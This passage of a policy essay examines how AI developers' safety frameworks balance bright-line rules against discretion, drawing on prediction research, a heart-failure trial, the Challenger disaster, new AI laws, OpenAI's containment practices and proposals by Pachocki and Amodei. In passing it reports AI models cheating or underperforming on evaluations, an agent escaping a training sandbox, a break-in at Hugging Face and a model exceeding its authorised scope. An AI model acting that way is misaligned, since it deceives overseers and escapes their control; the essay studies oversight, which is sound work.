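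Williams and Freund think the rewrite was better than relying on that clause. Anthropic could have kept the commitment and paused, which would have meant falling behind. It could have kept it and used the clause, which would have given it an incentive to argue that its own contribution to the risk was small even when it wasn't. They prefer the third option, dropping the commitment and explaining why, though they worry that other companies will loosen their frameworks without adding any transparency. Their first reaction to the rewrite was rather negative, but they came to see it more positively, partly because they had never expected Anthropic to pause.

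Karnofsky objects that using the clause would have alarmed nobody and would have taught other companies that they could drop commitments that became inconvenient. In the terms of the example, he thinks the penalty for using it was close to zero. But if Anthropic could have escaped so easily, it is hard to see why declaring a threshold crossed would have been ruinous. The two claims are consistent only if the clause did not cover the case he feared. It may not have, because it applied only if a rival had passed the threshold or was about to, and Anthropic might have reached it first with nobody close behind.

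Anthropic could have closed that gap without reversing the default. The old policy required strong safeguards until the company had evidence of a reckless competitor, whereas the new one starts from weaker safeguards and requires stronger ones only if the company has evidence about competitors. The two policies differ most when nobody knows what competitors are doing, which Anthropic expects to be common. A better clause could have let the company proceed without declaring that the danger was certain, provided that it disclosed its missing safeguards and its evidence about competitors, got approval from the board and the Trust, and renewed that approval every few months.

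Version 3 contains much of this in its requirements for cases where Anthropic relies on the risk that rivals pose. But those requirements apply only if Anthropic first concludes that the risk across the industry is high, and a pause is no longer the default if it fails to meet them. Anthropic was right to give up a promise it did not intend to keep and to stop committing to safeguards it had never defined. Its reasons do not show that it also had to give up pausing as the default.

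In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei proposes laws that would block companies from training or deploying models that reach certain thresholds unless their safety and security had improved to match. This is close to the commitment that Anthropic dropped, except that it would also bind Anthropic's rivals. Amodei still calls a pause in AI development infeasible and undesirable, and writes that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that it could not build AI safely. Mowshowitz's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) objects that Amodei gives no reason to think Anthropic would recognise when it could no longer build AI safely.

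### What the pressure on the finding shows

Anthropic would be less likely to recognise this if it had a strong reason not to. Karnofsky writes that declaring a model over one of the higher thresholds could have been extremely damaging, because the policy would then have required a pause or slowdown. He describes feeling "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that models lacked the relevant abilities and that safeguards were on track, though he does not think Anthropic made any unreasonable calls.

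Karnofsky's account is better evidence than the pattern of past decisions, which can look the same whether a company is honest or biased. He was close to the work, and the statement is awkward for his employer. Thomas also thinks that the original approach distorted people's incentives and judgment. But Karnofsky had some motive to emphasise the pressure, because it was one of his reasons for wanting the policy changed. His account shows that at least one senior person felt the pressure, but it does not identify any finding that would have been different without it. The pressure could also have affected his judgment that the findings were reasonable.

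Anthropic responded mainly by reducing the consequences of finding that a model has crossed a threshold. The same testimony supports keeping the consequences heavy and having someone who does not bear them decide whether a model has crossed. Suppose ten future models will be dangerous enough to cross a threshold. Under heavy consequences, the company might admit that three have crossed it and pause for all three, whereas under light ones it might admit nine and pause for one. Lighter consequences lead to more honest reporting but fewer pauses, so they are an improvement only if the extra reports lead someone to act. Karnofsky expects governments and rivals to do little in response to a warning, which weakens his own case for lighter consequences. The reports could still help Anthropic direct its safety work.

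An outside body might find eight of the ten and require a pause for each, though it would probably also stop some harmless models. Karnofsky gives practical reasons for caution about outside review. Reviewers would see highly sensitive information, and Anthropic would have little recourse if they published an unreasonable verdict. Many people with the right expertise have friends at the company or work for nonprofits that its employees might fund. These are reasons to choose reviewers carefully, and perhaps to start with a trial period, but they don't make the company's own finding more reliable. Outside review required by law is a separate matter.

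Lighter consequences in the policy also can't remove other pressures. Anthropic became a listed company in November 2026, and calling its best model unacceptably dangerous in a Risk Report could hurt its share price, alarm its customers and attract regulators' scrutiny, even though the policy no longer requires a pause. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer still normally approve that report.

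## Do experts who may override a rule do better than the rule?

As Schauer argued, whether a rule does better than the person who would otherwise decide is an empirical question. Nobody can answer it directly for AI releases, because developers make only a few a year and rarely find out whether a model they cleared was dangerous or one they held back was harmless. Other fields have much longer records, including cases where someone saw a rule's result and could override it.

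### Experts against formulas

In the 1940s psychologists disagreed about how to predict outcomes for individuals, such as whether a patient would recover or a prisoner would reoffend. Some held that because every person is unique, a clinician who knows the case should do better than a statistic based on other people. In *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the American psychologist Paul Meehl answered that both methods produce predictions, so we can compare them by counting how many come true. In the clinical method, an expert considers the facts informally and reaches a view. In the mechanical method, a fixed procedure such as an equation turns the facts into a prediction, so two people who apply it to the same facts get the same answer.

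*Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) combined 136 studies of human health and behaviour and found that mechanical prediction was about 10% more accurate on average. It did substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis, while clinicians did substantially better in 6% to 16%. In roughly half, neither had a clear lead. Meehl made a stronger claim in a 1996 preface to his book, quoted in Rufus Pollock's *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, that no more than 5% of studies favoured the clinicians. Even on the 2000 paper's more cautious figures, the fixed procedure is the better choice for someone who doesn't know which method suits the case.

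Meehl allowed an exception, now known as the broken-leg case. An equation might give a 90% chance that a certain professor will go to the cinema tonight. But if he broke his leg this morning, anyone who knows that should ignore the equation, which leaves out broken legs because they are rare.

However, experts can see exceptions where there are none. Suppose a formula is right in 80 cases out of 100 and an expert reverses its answer in 10 of the 100. If she picks those 10 no better than chance, she corrects 2 errors and creates 8 on average, and accuracy falls to 74%. To improve on the formula, she has to be right in more than half of her reversals, although the formula is wrong in only a fifth of cases overall.

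AI evaluations do produce broken-leg cases, such as when answers leak into training data or a model cheats, as METR found with GPT-5.6 Sol. A score alone doesn't reveal either problem. But a developer close to a launch has a motive to look harder for leaked answers than for signs that the model underperformed on purpose. Leaked answers suggest that the model is weaker than its score, while deliberate underperformance suggests that it is stronger. A framework could limit this bias by listing the acceptable exceptions in advance and requiring evidence for each. For a leak, the developer might have to find the questions in the training data and then run the test again with new ones.

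The main finding applies less well here. Researchers usually build a prediction formula from many past cases with known outcomes. No record exists of which AI models have caused harm and which have not, so Anthropic's cut-off of 2.8 times for the uplift trial was an expert estimate. Comparing that estimate with the company's later judgment therefore means comparing two expert judgments, one of them written down before the results.

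The studies also compared ways of combining information, so they don't count against using experts to gather it. A developer could ask specialists to rate each piece of evidence separately, then combine the ratings by a procedure fixed beforehand. For Claude Opus 4, this would have meant deciding in advance what to conclude if one virology task pointed to ASL-3 and the other did not.

### When managers and planners overrule the numbers

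Many of those studies compared an expert with a formula, whereas a chief executive with a safety framework sees the rule's answer and then decides whether to follow it. Hiring managers are in a similar position. Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018), in *Discretion in Hiring*, studied 15 firms that introduced a test for applicants to low-skilled service jobs. ERE's *Tests Are Better at Hiring Than You*, a trade report, gives the sample as 300,000 hires. According to an earlier version of *Discretion in Hiring*, the firms' 131 locations adopted the test at different times, so the economists could compare hires made with and without it. Workers hired with the test stayed about 15% longer, which matters in jobs where people leave quickly and spend much of their time in training.

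Managers could still choose an applicant whom the test rated lower. Among managers who faced similar applicants, those who did this more often hired workers who left sooner. Hoffman and his co-authors concluded that managers often overrule the test because they are biased or mistaken, and not only because they know something it doesn't measure. However, nobody assigned managers at random to overrule the test, and those who do it often may differ in other ways that make workers leave.

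AI executives argue for discretion on the grounds that they know things the test doesn't measure, and these managers could have said the same. The study is a reason to doubt that this knowledge usually outweighs the decider's own preferences. A hiring manager may simply like an applicant, but an AI executive has a large financial stake that nearly always favours release.

But a firm learns within months whether a worker has stayed, so it can find out which managers make good exceptions. An AI developer can't learn this way from catastrophes, but it can test narrower predictions. If it overrides a threshold because it expects its filters to hold, it can write down how many serious jailbreaks it expects in the next three months and then count them.

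Sales forecasting offers the best evidence for overriding. Supply-chain companies commonly start with a computer's forecast of demand for each product, which their planners then adjust for information it leaves out, such as a coming promotion. Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2009), in *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments*, collected more than 60,000 forecasts and outcomes from four companies. In three of the four, the adjustments improved accuracy on average.

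The average combined very different results for different kinds of adjustment. Large adjustments tended to help most, while small ones often made the forecast worse. This is probably because planners make large changes only when they have definite news, such as the loss of a major customer, and small ones when the number seems a little off. Upward adjustments improved forecasts much less often than downward ones and were more often in the wrong direction. Fildes and colleagues took this as a sign of general optimism.

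An AI developer would be making the equivalent of a small upward adjustment if it decided that leaked questions had added five points to Heron's 63% and lowered the score to 58%, just under the line. The correction is small, imprecise and in the direction the company wants. Correcting the result because the test had been run on the wrong version of the model would be equivalent to a useful adjustment. The planners' results give a reason to accept the second correction and distrust the first, even when both come from the same honest team. The planners also had feedback on thousands of products, so one who made bad adjustments could have learned to stop.

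Releasing a dangerous model is worse than stopping a safe one, which strengthens the case against giving experts an equal right to override the rule in both directions. With the 20-to-1 losses used earlier for Claude Opus 4, a 5% suspicion that a model is dangerous would justify stopping it even if the rule had cleared it, but releasing a model that the rule had flagged would take about 95% confidence that it is safe.

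### A boundary that a committee did not follow

Clinical trials have long combined a numerical line with expert judgment. During a trial, a data monitoring committee reviews the results so far, which the doctors and the company paying for the trial normally don't see. The committee can recommend stopping early if a drug is clearly working or clearly harmful. Repeated reviews make a striking result more likely to appear by chance, so the trial's planners set a boundary that the evidence must cross. DeMets, Pocock and Julian, in *The agonising negative trend in monitoring of clinical trials*, describe such boundaries as "objective guidelines" and not absolute rules.

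A trial programme called CHARM tested the drug candesartan against a placebo in 7,599 people with heart failure. Pocock, Wang and colleagues (2005), in *The Data Monitoring Experience in the Candesartan in Heart Failure Assessment*, describe how its committee used a boundary for deaths. The boundary was a p-value, the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the drug had no effect. For the first 18 months the p-value had to be below 0.0001, and after that below 0.001. The committee looked seven times:

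| Date | Deaths on candesartan | Deaths on placebo | p-value | Boundary | Crossed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 1999 | 8 | 4 | 0.3 | 0.0001 | No |
| March 2000 | 76 | 123 | 0.0007 | 0.0001 | No |
| July 2000 | 133 | 198 | 0.0002 | 0.0001 | No |
| March 2001 | 260 | 339 | 0.0006 | 0.001 | Yes |
| August 2001 | 387 | 474 | 0.00103 | 0.001 | No, narrowly |
| February 2002 | 556 | 631 | 0.009 | 0.001 | No |
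| August 2002 | 682 | 756 | 0.015 | 0.001 | No |
| End of trial | 886 | 945 | 0.055 | None | |

In March 2001 the three members unanimously recommended continuing the programme. Only one of its three trials showed a significant difference in deaths on its own, and many reports of hospital admissions had not yet been checked. Patients had not yet taken the drug for long, although the programme was meant to measure its effect over two years or more. No earlier trial had shown that the drug saved lives in heart failure, and a small one had found weak evidence of the opposite. The members also knew that trials stopped when the results look impressive tend to exaggerate the benefit. The reduction in the death rate was 24% at that review and 9% at the end of the programme.

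The decision seems to have caused few extra deaths, if any. After the March 2001 look, the trial recorded 626 further deaths on candesartan and 606 on placebo. Patients on placebo did miss a benefit, because over the whole trial candesartan reduced a combined measure of heart-related deaths and hospital admissions for heart failure by 16%. The committee's three members wrote the account with one other person, so they were judging their own decision. A single success also doesn't show how often such departures from a rule turn out well.

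The boundary was useful too. By p-value, the evidence was stronger in July 2000 than when the boundary was finally crossed, but the stricter early limit counted against stopping. The committee's charter required both a crossed boundary and proof beyond reasonable doubt that would be likely to change medical practice. The committee could therefore use its judgment to keep going after the boundary was crossed, but not to stop before then. The charter also made it easier to stop for harm than for benefit. After 18 months, the p-value limit for harm was 0.01, ten times the limit for benefit.

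A safety framework could use the same arrangement by allowing a release only if the model scores below the line and the reviewers are satisfied. In the Heron case, reviewers could then block a model that scored 58% but helped 16 of 20 novices, which the strict framework would have let through. A model that scored 63% because of leaked questions would have to wait for a clean test. The drawback is that this would delay some harmless models, since either a high score or an objection from the reviewers is enough to block a release.

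Who makes the judgment matters as much as the boundary. AstraZeneca sponsored CHARM but did not see results by treatment group while the trial was running. *SPIRIT 2025 explanation and elaboration* (2025), a guideline for trial protocols, says researchers should state who will see interim results, who makes the final decision to stop, and how independent the committee is from the sponsor. At an AI company, the executive who would gain from a release usually sees all the results and makes the decision.

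Clinical trials are also easier to judge than AI evaluations. Deaths are unambiguous, half the patients provide a comparison, and the committee can wait six months for more data. Most dangerous-capability tests measure something much less directly related to the harm.

### Six waivers before Challenger

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart shortly after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Rubber O-rings had failed to seal a joint in one of its two solid rocket boosters, and hot gas escaped. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident (the Rogers Commission) found that NASA had a rule that should have stopped the shuttle from flying with this fault, but the manager who imposed the rule had waived it for every flight since.

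In June 1985, engineers at Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's boosters, inspected one that had flown in April. The main O-ring in a nozzle joint had never sealed, and the backup ring had begun to erode. In response, Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters for NASA, imposed a launch constraint. Under NASA's definition, this held up launches until somebody had resolved the problem or had enough reason to conclude that it would not recur. Mulloy then waived the constraint for six flights in a row before Challenger. He testified that he understood the constraint as a duty to check whether the latest damage was still within past experience.

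The range of damage covered by past experience kept growing, though. In 1984 NASA accepted the erosion because it expected a ring to lose at most 0.090 inches, and a test had shown that a ring would still seal with 0.095 inches missing. Later tests raised that figure to 0.125 inches. On the April 1985 flight, one ring lost 0.171 inches. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the Commission, compared the reasoning to "a kind of Russian roulette", because each safe return became a reason to accept a little more damage.

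Before Challenger, 24 shuttle flights had come back safely. If each had carried a 12% risk of disaster, there would still have been about a 5% chance of 24 safe flights in a row. The same arithmetic applies to AI releases. If each release carried a 26% risk of catastrophe, there would still be about a 5% chance of ten releases without one. A developer that has released ten models without a catastrophe therefore has very little evidence that its safeguards are adequate.

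On the evening before Challenger's launch, Thiokol's engineers recommended against flying if the O-rings were colder than 53°F, the lowest temperature on any earlier flight. The forecast for launch time was about 26°F. One NASA official said the recommendation appalled him. During a break that Thiokol's managers requested, a senior executive told the vice president of engineering, Robert Lund, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. About 30 minutes later, the company recommended launching. Lund told the Presidential Commission that his side had been trying to prove that the motor would fail, although NASA normally expected it to prove that the motor was ready. Anthropic's clause on doubt was meant to prevent this kind of reversal.

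The managers also missed a pattern that a simple count would have revealed. They looked at the temperatures of the flights with damaged rings and saw no trend. The Commission added the flights without damage and found that rings had been damaged on all four flights at 63°F or below, but on only three of the 20 flights at 66°F or above. If temperature made no difference, the four coldest flights would all be among the seven damaged ones about once in 300 times. That figure somewhat overstates the evidence, because the Commission chose the dividing line after seeing the data. Still, a rule requiring a table of every flight would have shown the pattern to the people deciding.

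Challenger was only partly a failure of expert judgment. The engineers who knew the joint best argued against the launch, and managers with a schedule to keep overruled them. But the engineers' judgment had drifted too. In August 1985, Thiokol told NASA that it was safe to keep flying under certain conditions while the company worked on a fix.

Diane Vaughan, a sociologist who studied the decision for a decade, disagreed with the Commission about what this history meant. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), she concluded that the accident came from "mistake, not misconduct", rather than from calculating managers who broke rules to stay on schedule. On her account, NASA's staff followed their procedures, and doing so gradually led them to treat a warning as normal. She called this the normalization of deviance. In Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*,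 she says that repeated repairs seemed to work because the shuttle kept returning.

In *The "Cog in the Machine" Manifesto*, Allinson objected that this account treats the launch as business as usual and its managers as cogs, and makes the disaster look inevitable. His objection is fair where responsibility is concerned, because particular people heard the engineers' warnings and chose to go ahead. The Commission's record also suggests that procedure was only partly followed. Mulloy had the authority to waive the constraint, but NASA required such constraints to be reported to the next level of management, and the managers at the two senior levels above him knew of neither the constraint nor the waivers.

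Vaughan's version is the more worrying one for anyone writing a safety framework. A company can guard against dishonest managers by hiring honest ones, but on her account honest managers would have made the same mistake. AI developers may be more exposed to it than NASA was, because NASA's engineers could measure the damage to the recovered boosters after each flight, whereas a developer sees only the misuse it detects. Both versions are reasons not to let the same person impose a constraint and waive it, as Mulloy did, and to make sure waivers are reported to the people who approve the launch. The Presidential Commission also found that nobody had thought to invite a safety representative to the teleconference on the eve of the launch.

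## Who besides the developer can constrain the decision?

An AI developer that writes its own safety framework has been largely free to waive it, like the shuttle manager who waived his own launch constraint. Lawmakers in California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have started to limit that freedom, mostly by requiring companies to follow the frameworks they write.

### What the laws require

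California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. These companies must publish and follow a framework that describes how they set thresholds, test models against them, choose safeguards based on the results, and review the results and safeguards before releasing a model or using it extensively in-house. Each company still decides where a threshold lies, who determines whether a model has crossed it, and how much doubt is acceptable.

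SB 53 also prohibits a company from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about whether it is following its framework, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. The state attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for each violation. A company that materially changes its framework has 30 days to publish the new text and its reasons for the change, so the law doesn't stop it from moving a threshold shortly before a launch.

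According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, the Hugging Face break-in fell outside the disclosure and enforcement rules of California's AI law, and OpenAI revealed it voluntarily. In August 2026 the company asked California to extend the law to models still in training or evaluation, so that developers would have to monitor them for attempts to break into other organisations' systems. This might reveal incidents sooner, but it would not determine when a developer has to stop.

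The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, comes closer to regulating the decision itself. Companies sign it voluntarily to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. For each serious risk, a signatory must define measurable tiers based on what a model can do, including at least one tier that the model has not reached. The company then decides whether the risk is acceptable, allowing a safety margin for the limits of its tests and safeguards. It may continue developing, selling or using the model only if it concludes that the risk is acceptable.

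This puts the burden of proof on the company, as Anthropic's clause on doubt did in 2025, because a company that cannot reach that conclusion may not proceed. But the company chooses the tiers and the margin. Regulators see more of the reasoning than the public does, because signatories give the EU's AI Office their frameworks and a report on each model but are allowed to publish only summaries.

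New York's legislature tried a more direct approach in June 2025 with a version of the RAISE Act that barred companies from releasing a model if this would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. This was a standard in the legal sense, and a court could have applied it regardless of the company's own framework. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that dropped the ban and brought the act close to SB 53. The amended act takes effect in January 2027. It gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days in California, and creates an oversight office in the state's financial regulator.

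Illinois's SB 315 adds outside audits. How much an audit constrains a decision depends on the text the auditor works from. Under the strict framework in the Heron example, an auditor could confirm that the model scored 63% and that the company had to stop. Under the loose one, the auditor could confirm only that the safety team wrote a memo and the chief executive considered it, unless the law also required her decision to be reasonable.

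### Does the law reward vague drafting?

A law that holds a company to its own published framework could encourage companies to publish looser ones. If Heron's developer publishes the strict framework and launches anyway, it breaks SB 53, and the test report proves it. If it publishes the loose framework, the same launch probably doesn't violate the law, so a cautious lawyer would recommend the loose one.

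Some of the evidence fits this worry. The Midas Project could accuse OpenAI of breaking the law over GPT-5.3-Codex because the company's framework listed a particular safeguard. A vaguer framework would have given the group less to cite. Anthropic and xAI both removed firm commitments from their frameworks in the first half of 2026, soon after SB 53 took effect.

OpenAI and Anthropic have also written separate documents for legal purposes. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* explains that the Preparedness Framework may define catastrophic risk differently and includes practices beyond what the law requires. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, takes Anthropic's equivalent as a sign that the company will write one document for the law and a different one "for real". If courts enforced only the legal document, a company could put its stricter promises in the other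 one, where nobody could hold it to them.

However, the frameworks were vague before SB 53 took effect, since the assessment that found twelve companies' commitments too loose to check dates from 2025. Anthropic gave other reasons for its rewrite, and xAI's limit on dishonesty was a poor measure of the risk in any case. A $1 million fine is tiny compared with the revenue from a frontier model. A separate legal document also does not clearly free a company from its other promises, because the ban on misleading statements covers whatever the company publishes about managing catastrophic risk.

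So companies have a motive to write vaguely, but nothing here proves that the law made any of them do it. A legal requirement for measurable tiers may not solve the problem, since xAI dropped its published limits in the same framework that adopted the language of the EU's Code.

### From principles to rules

In *From Principles to Rules*, Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) asked how specific a regulator's requirements should be. A principle might be that AI systems should be safe and secure, while a rule might require developers to test for dangerous capabilities using a particular protocol. They list mostly the same trade-offs as legal theorists, but add that rules can encourage box-ticking and that principles suit a regulator that doesn't yet know which behaviour would serve its purpose.

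They recommend starting with principles, having regulators closely supervise how developers apply them, and urgently building up the regulators' expertise. Requirements should probably become more specific over time, and some can do so sooner than others. This advice assumes three things: that the risks are poorly understood and changing fast, that many safety practices are new, and that developers are best placed to improve those practices. As the first two become less true, the case for rules gets stronger.

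SB 53 gives developers the freedom that Schuett and colleagues wanted, but without the close supervision that was supposed to come with it. If nobody supervises how a company applies a principle, the company judges itself, as it did under the loose framework. The third assumption also needs care, because a developer may know best how to build a safeguard and still judge poorly whether it can release a model without one.

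Their argument allows some parts of a framework to become rules before others. Regulators could already write rules about how many attempts a model gets on a test, when a developer must record the result, and who has to receive it. They could do this without knowing which score is dangerous, and the rules would prevent some of the problems described earlier, such as choosing the lowest of five scores. The threshold for biological weapons is a much worse candidate for a rule, since even a large laboratory trial gave Anthropic an ambiguous answer.

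### Combining rules with judgment

One way to combine bright-line rules with judgment is to fix the trigger in advance and decide the response case by case. Magic's benchmark threshold, for example, led to more testing rather than an automatic halt. A false alarm then leads only to a round of testing, so the company can set the line low. The EU's Code has a similar structure. The weakness is that a company can hold one review after another and still approve every model.

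A second design lets decision-makers use their judgment to tighten a rule but not to loosen it, as the charter of the heart-failure trial did for stopping early. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposes the same approach for federal law, with a minimum standard that states could exceed in most areas and a waiting period that an agency could extend.

Legislators and developers also require written reasons. SB 53 requires a justification for material changes to a framework, and Anthropic's Risk Reports must explain why a model's benefits justify its risks. Critics can test these reasons, but the Heron memo shows that true statements can support either decision. The reasons would be more useful if the company recorded beforehand which result would change its decision.

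The laws described here do not require a developer's amendments to its safety framework to apply only to later models. The US Constitution uses a similar delay to address a different conflict of interest. Under the Twenty-seventh Amendment, a change in the pay of members of Congress takes effect only after the next House election, so members cannot immediately raise their own salaries. Kydland and Prescott proposed a two-year delay for economic rules for the same purpose. Restricting amendments to later models would make it harder to correct a rule that stops harmless models, though an exception for changes approved by an outside body could deal with urgent cases. Amendments that make rules stricter could still apply at once.

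Outside reviewers can address choices that a published rule doesn't cover, such as which prompts and which version of a model the testers use. In September 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI committed to embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company with access similar to an employee's. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that Amodei compares the arrangement to bank supervision. Mowshowitz argues that the companies have not delivered the full access they promised, partly because they want to protect their intellectual property. Even with full access, evaluators can only report a bad decision unless they or a regulator have the power to stop it.

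### How OpenAI has decided since July 2026

Since the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI has relied heavily on judgment, checked by a safety review before each new stage. During training, when OpenAI is least sure how a model will behave, it depends mainly on containment and monitoring. It restricts what the model can do inside its sandbox, runs the work on separate virtual machines, and cuts the whole computing cluster off from the internet. It then has teams of its strongest models try to break out.

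The company wants to turn such measures into safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The aviation and nuclear power industries already use them. In a safety case for training, the developer might claim that the model can't reach the internet, divide that claim into smaller ones about the sandbox, the virtual machines and the network, and cite the break-out tests as evidence for each. A reviewer can then challenge a specific step. The developer has to make the case before it proceeds, so a lack of evidence counts against continuing.

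A safety case can still rest on a hidden bad assumption. Suppose each of the three barriers would fail against one determined attempt in ten. If the failures are independent, all three fail together one time in a thousand. But if a shared flaw also lets the model past all of them one time in a hundred, the total is about 1.1%, eleven times as high. Somebody has to judge whether the barriers share a flaw, and the people who built them may be the least likely to notice. OpenAI calls full safety cases "an aspirational north star" and concedes that AI developers will find it hard to match the rigour of aviation, because new abilities emerge as models grow stronger.

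OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group advises the company's leaders, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees these decisions. OpenAI announced in 2024 that the committee could delay a release until the company had addressed safety concerns. Zico Kolter chairs it, and the OpenAI Foundation announced in September 2026 that Paul Christiano, whose ideas shaped the first if-then commitments, would join. The committee belongs to the foundation's board and governs safety across the company, so it is further removed from a launch than the chief executive is. But in its November description, OpenAI wrote only that decisions "may be reviewed" with the advisory group and overseen by the committee, which doesn't guarantee that either will examine a given model.

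GPT-6.1 Astra is the clearest case in which judgment stopped a release. OpenAI had planned to release it publicly in October 2026. On 28 September, Reuters relayed a WSJ report that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope during internal tests, meaning it sometimes did things its instructions did not permit (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*). OpenAI later confirmed it had held the model back.

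The Preparedness Framework sets capability thresholds for biology, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement, but none for staying within scope. A Critical rating in cybersecurity would not by itself have prevented the release, as the earlier release of GPT-6 Astra shows. A company that considered only its numerical thresholds could therefore have gone ahead. This is good evidence that discretion can catch a danger that a rule's writers did not anticipate, and that a developer will sometimes use discretion against its own commercial interest.

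This is weaker evidence that discretion will regularly do so. OpenAI was under unusual pressure that month. It had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models after an agent escaped a training sandbox (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*), and another serious incident would have been very damaging. OpenAI also published no limit on how often a model may exceed its scope, so when it does release a successor, outsiders won't be able to tell whether the model improved enough or the company became more tolerant.

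### A shared limit without a number

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that no AI company cross a set of common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, until companies can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) quotes his essay, "Perplexity and Intelligence", at length.

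To measure perplexity, a test feeds the model a passage one token (a short piece of text) at a time and records the probability it gave to each token that actually came next. Log-perplexity is the average of the negative logarithms of those probabilities, so a lower figure means better prediction. OpenAI published figures for its models on code that it had kept out of their training data:

| Model or stage | Log-perplexity | Typical probability given to the correct token |
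|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | About 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | About 0.91 | 40% |
| Model that began solving open mathematics problems | About 0.76 | 47% |
| Range in which OpenAI expects further transformative abilities | 0.68 to 0.70 | 50% to 51% |

The percentages are conversions of OpenAI's figures, assuming natural logarithms, and are geometric averages.

Perplexity has advantages as a trigger. Developers can measure it as soon as they have a base model, before further training teaches the model to refuse questions. A long test contains so many tokens that chance barely affects the average, whereas chance can noticeably shift the score on a set of 100 tasks. A limit on perplexity would also apply whatever training method produced the improvement, which matters because Pachocki fears that AI could speed up research on training methods as early as 2027.

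Comparing log-perplexity across companies is harder. Suppose two models predict the same passage equally well, each with a total log loss of 200. If one company's software splits the passage into 250 tokens and the other's splits it into 200, their log-perplexities are 0.80 and 1.00. Dividing by the number of characters instead would remove this difference, but companies would still have to agree on a test text that none of them had trained on. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* points out that different training data also cause problems.

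Pachocki acknowledges a more serious gap, which is that letting a model reason step by step makes it more capable without lowering its perplexity. A limit based on perplexity alone would miss that improvement, and adding other evaluations to catch it would again require judgment.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, took up the idea on 30 November. OpenAI wants the proof of safeguards required at the first shared threshold to show whether people can still monitor what models do. The limits could loosen as safety techniques and human abilities improve.

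The proposal leaves all four points of a framework at least partly open. It names a measure for the trigger but no number, and it doesn't say who would make the finding, what would happen to a company that crossed the limit, or who could change it. International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) relays a Reuters report that Pachocki's essay also left open what the safety milestone would be, how to measure it and who would verify it. Choosing the number will be contentious, because a limit just beyond OpenAI's current position would let its rivals catch up, and one far beyond it would restrain nobody for some time. Publishing the figures still gave other companies something specific to accept or dispute.

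### Amodei's proposed law

Amodei published his own proposals the same day. He had argued in June that transparency laws were not enough. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that he wanted mandatory testing for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research. His November essay proposes extending regulation further into development, before a model reaches the public.

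Amodei lists five elements for a law covering frontier companies. Companies would have to assess risks when they start training a new frontier model, when they start using it internally, and when they release it. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test the models, and every frontier company would have to admit embedded evaluators. Companies would also have to wait before using a much stronger model to help build its successor, and safety requirements would rise with capability.

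These proposals use both rules and standards. According to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), authorities could block a model's training, internal use or release if the model posed an unacceptable risk to society, provided they followed clear procedures. This is a standard that a regulator would apply. The waiting period, which would last 60 to 90 days at first with an exception for safety work, is closer to a bright-line rule because its length wouldn't depend on how dangerous anyone thought the model was. Someone would still have to decide whether the model was enough of an advance to trigger it. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version on itself.

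Amodei prefers capability thresholds tied to safeguards over caps on computing power. He would let a qualified agency, such as the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, set the thresholds, but he suggests no values. Under a safety framework, the company both sets the thresholds and decides whether it has met the conditions for crossing them. Amodei's proposal would give the first role to the agency and remove the company's final say in the second. It also depends on regulatory expertise that Schuett and colleagues thought governments urgently needed to build.

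Mowshowitz supports the proposals but doubts that they have enough force yet. He doesn't see how a law could specify a risk report that a reluctant company would find hard to game, and he wants to know who would audit the reports and judge whether they were adequate. Liability might help where the rules fall short. Amodei wants companies to remain responsible for harm caused by their lack of reasonable care, even if they have complied with the regulations. Courts could then apply a standard of reasonable care as well as the rules, much as Cardozo did in the railway crossing case.

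Others consider the whole approach too weak. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI that is too powerful for humans to control. A ban would make it unnecessary to decide which safeguards are sufficient, but regulators would still need a way to tell when a model had become too powerful to control.

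Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, expects the politics to change when Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027. Democratic leaders have joined calls for an AI bill, but President Trump has dismissed calls for regulation, and the White House may resist any bill.
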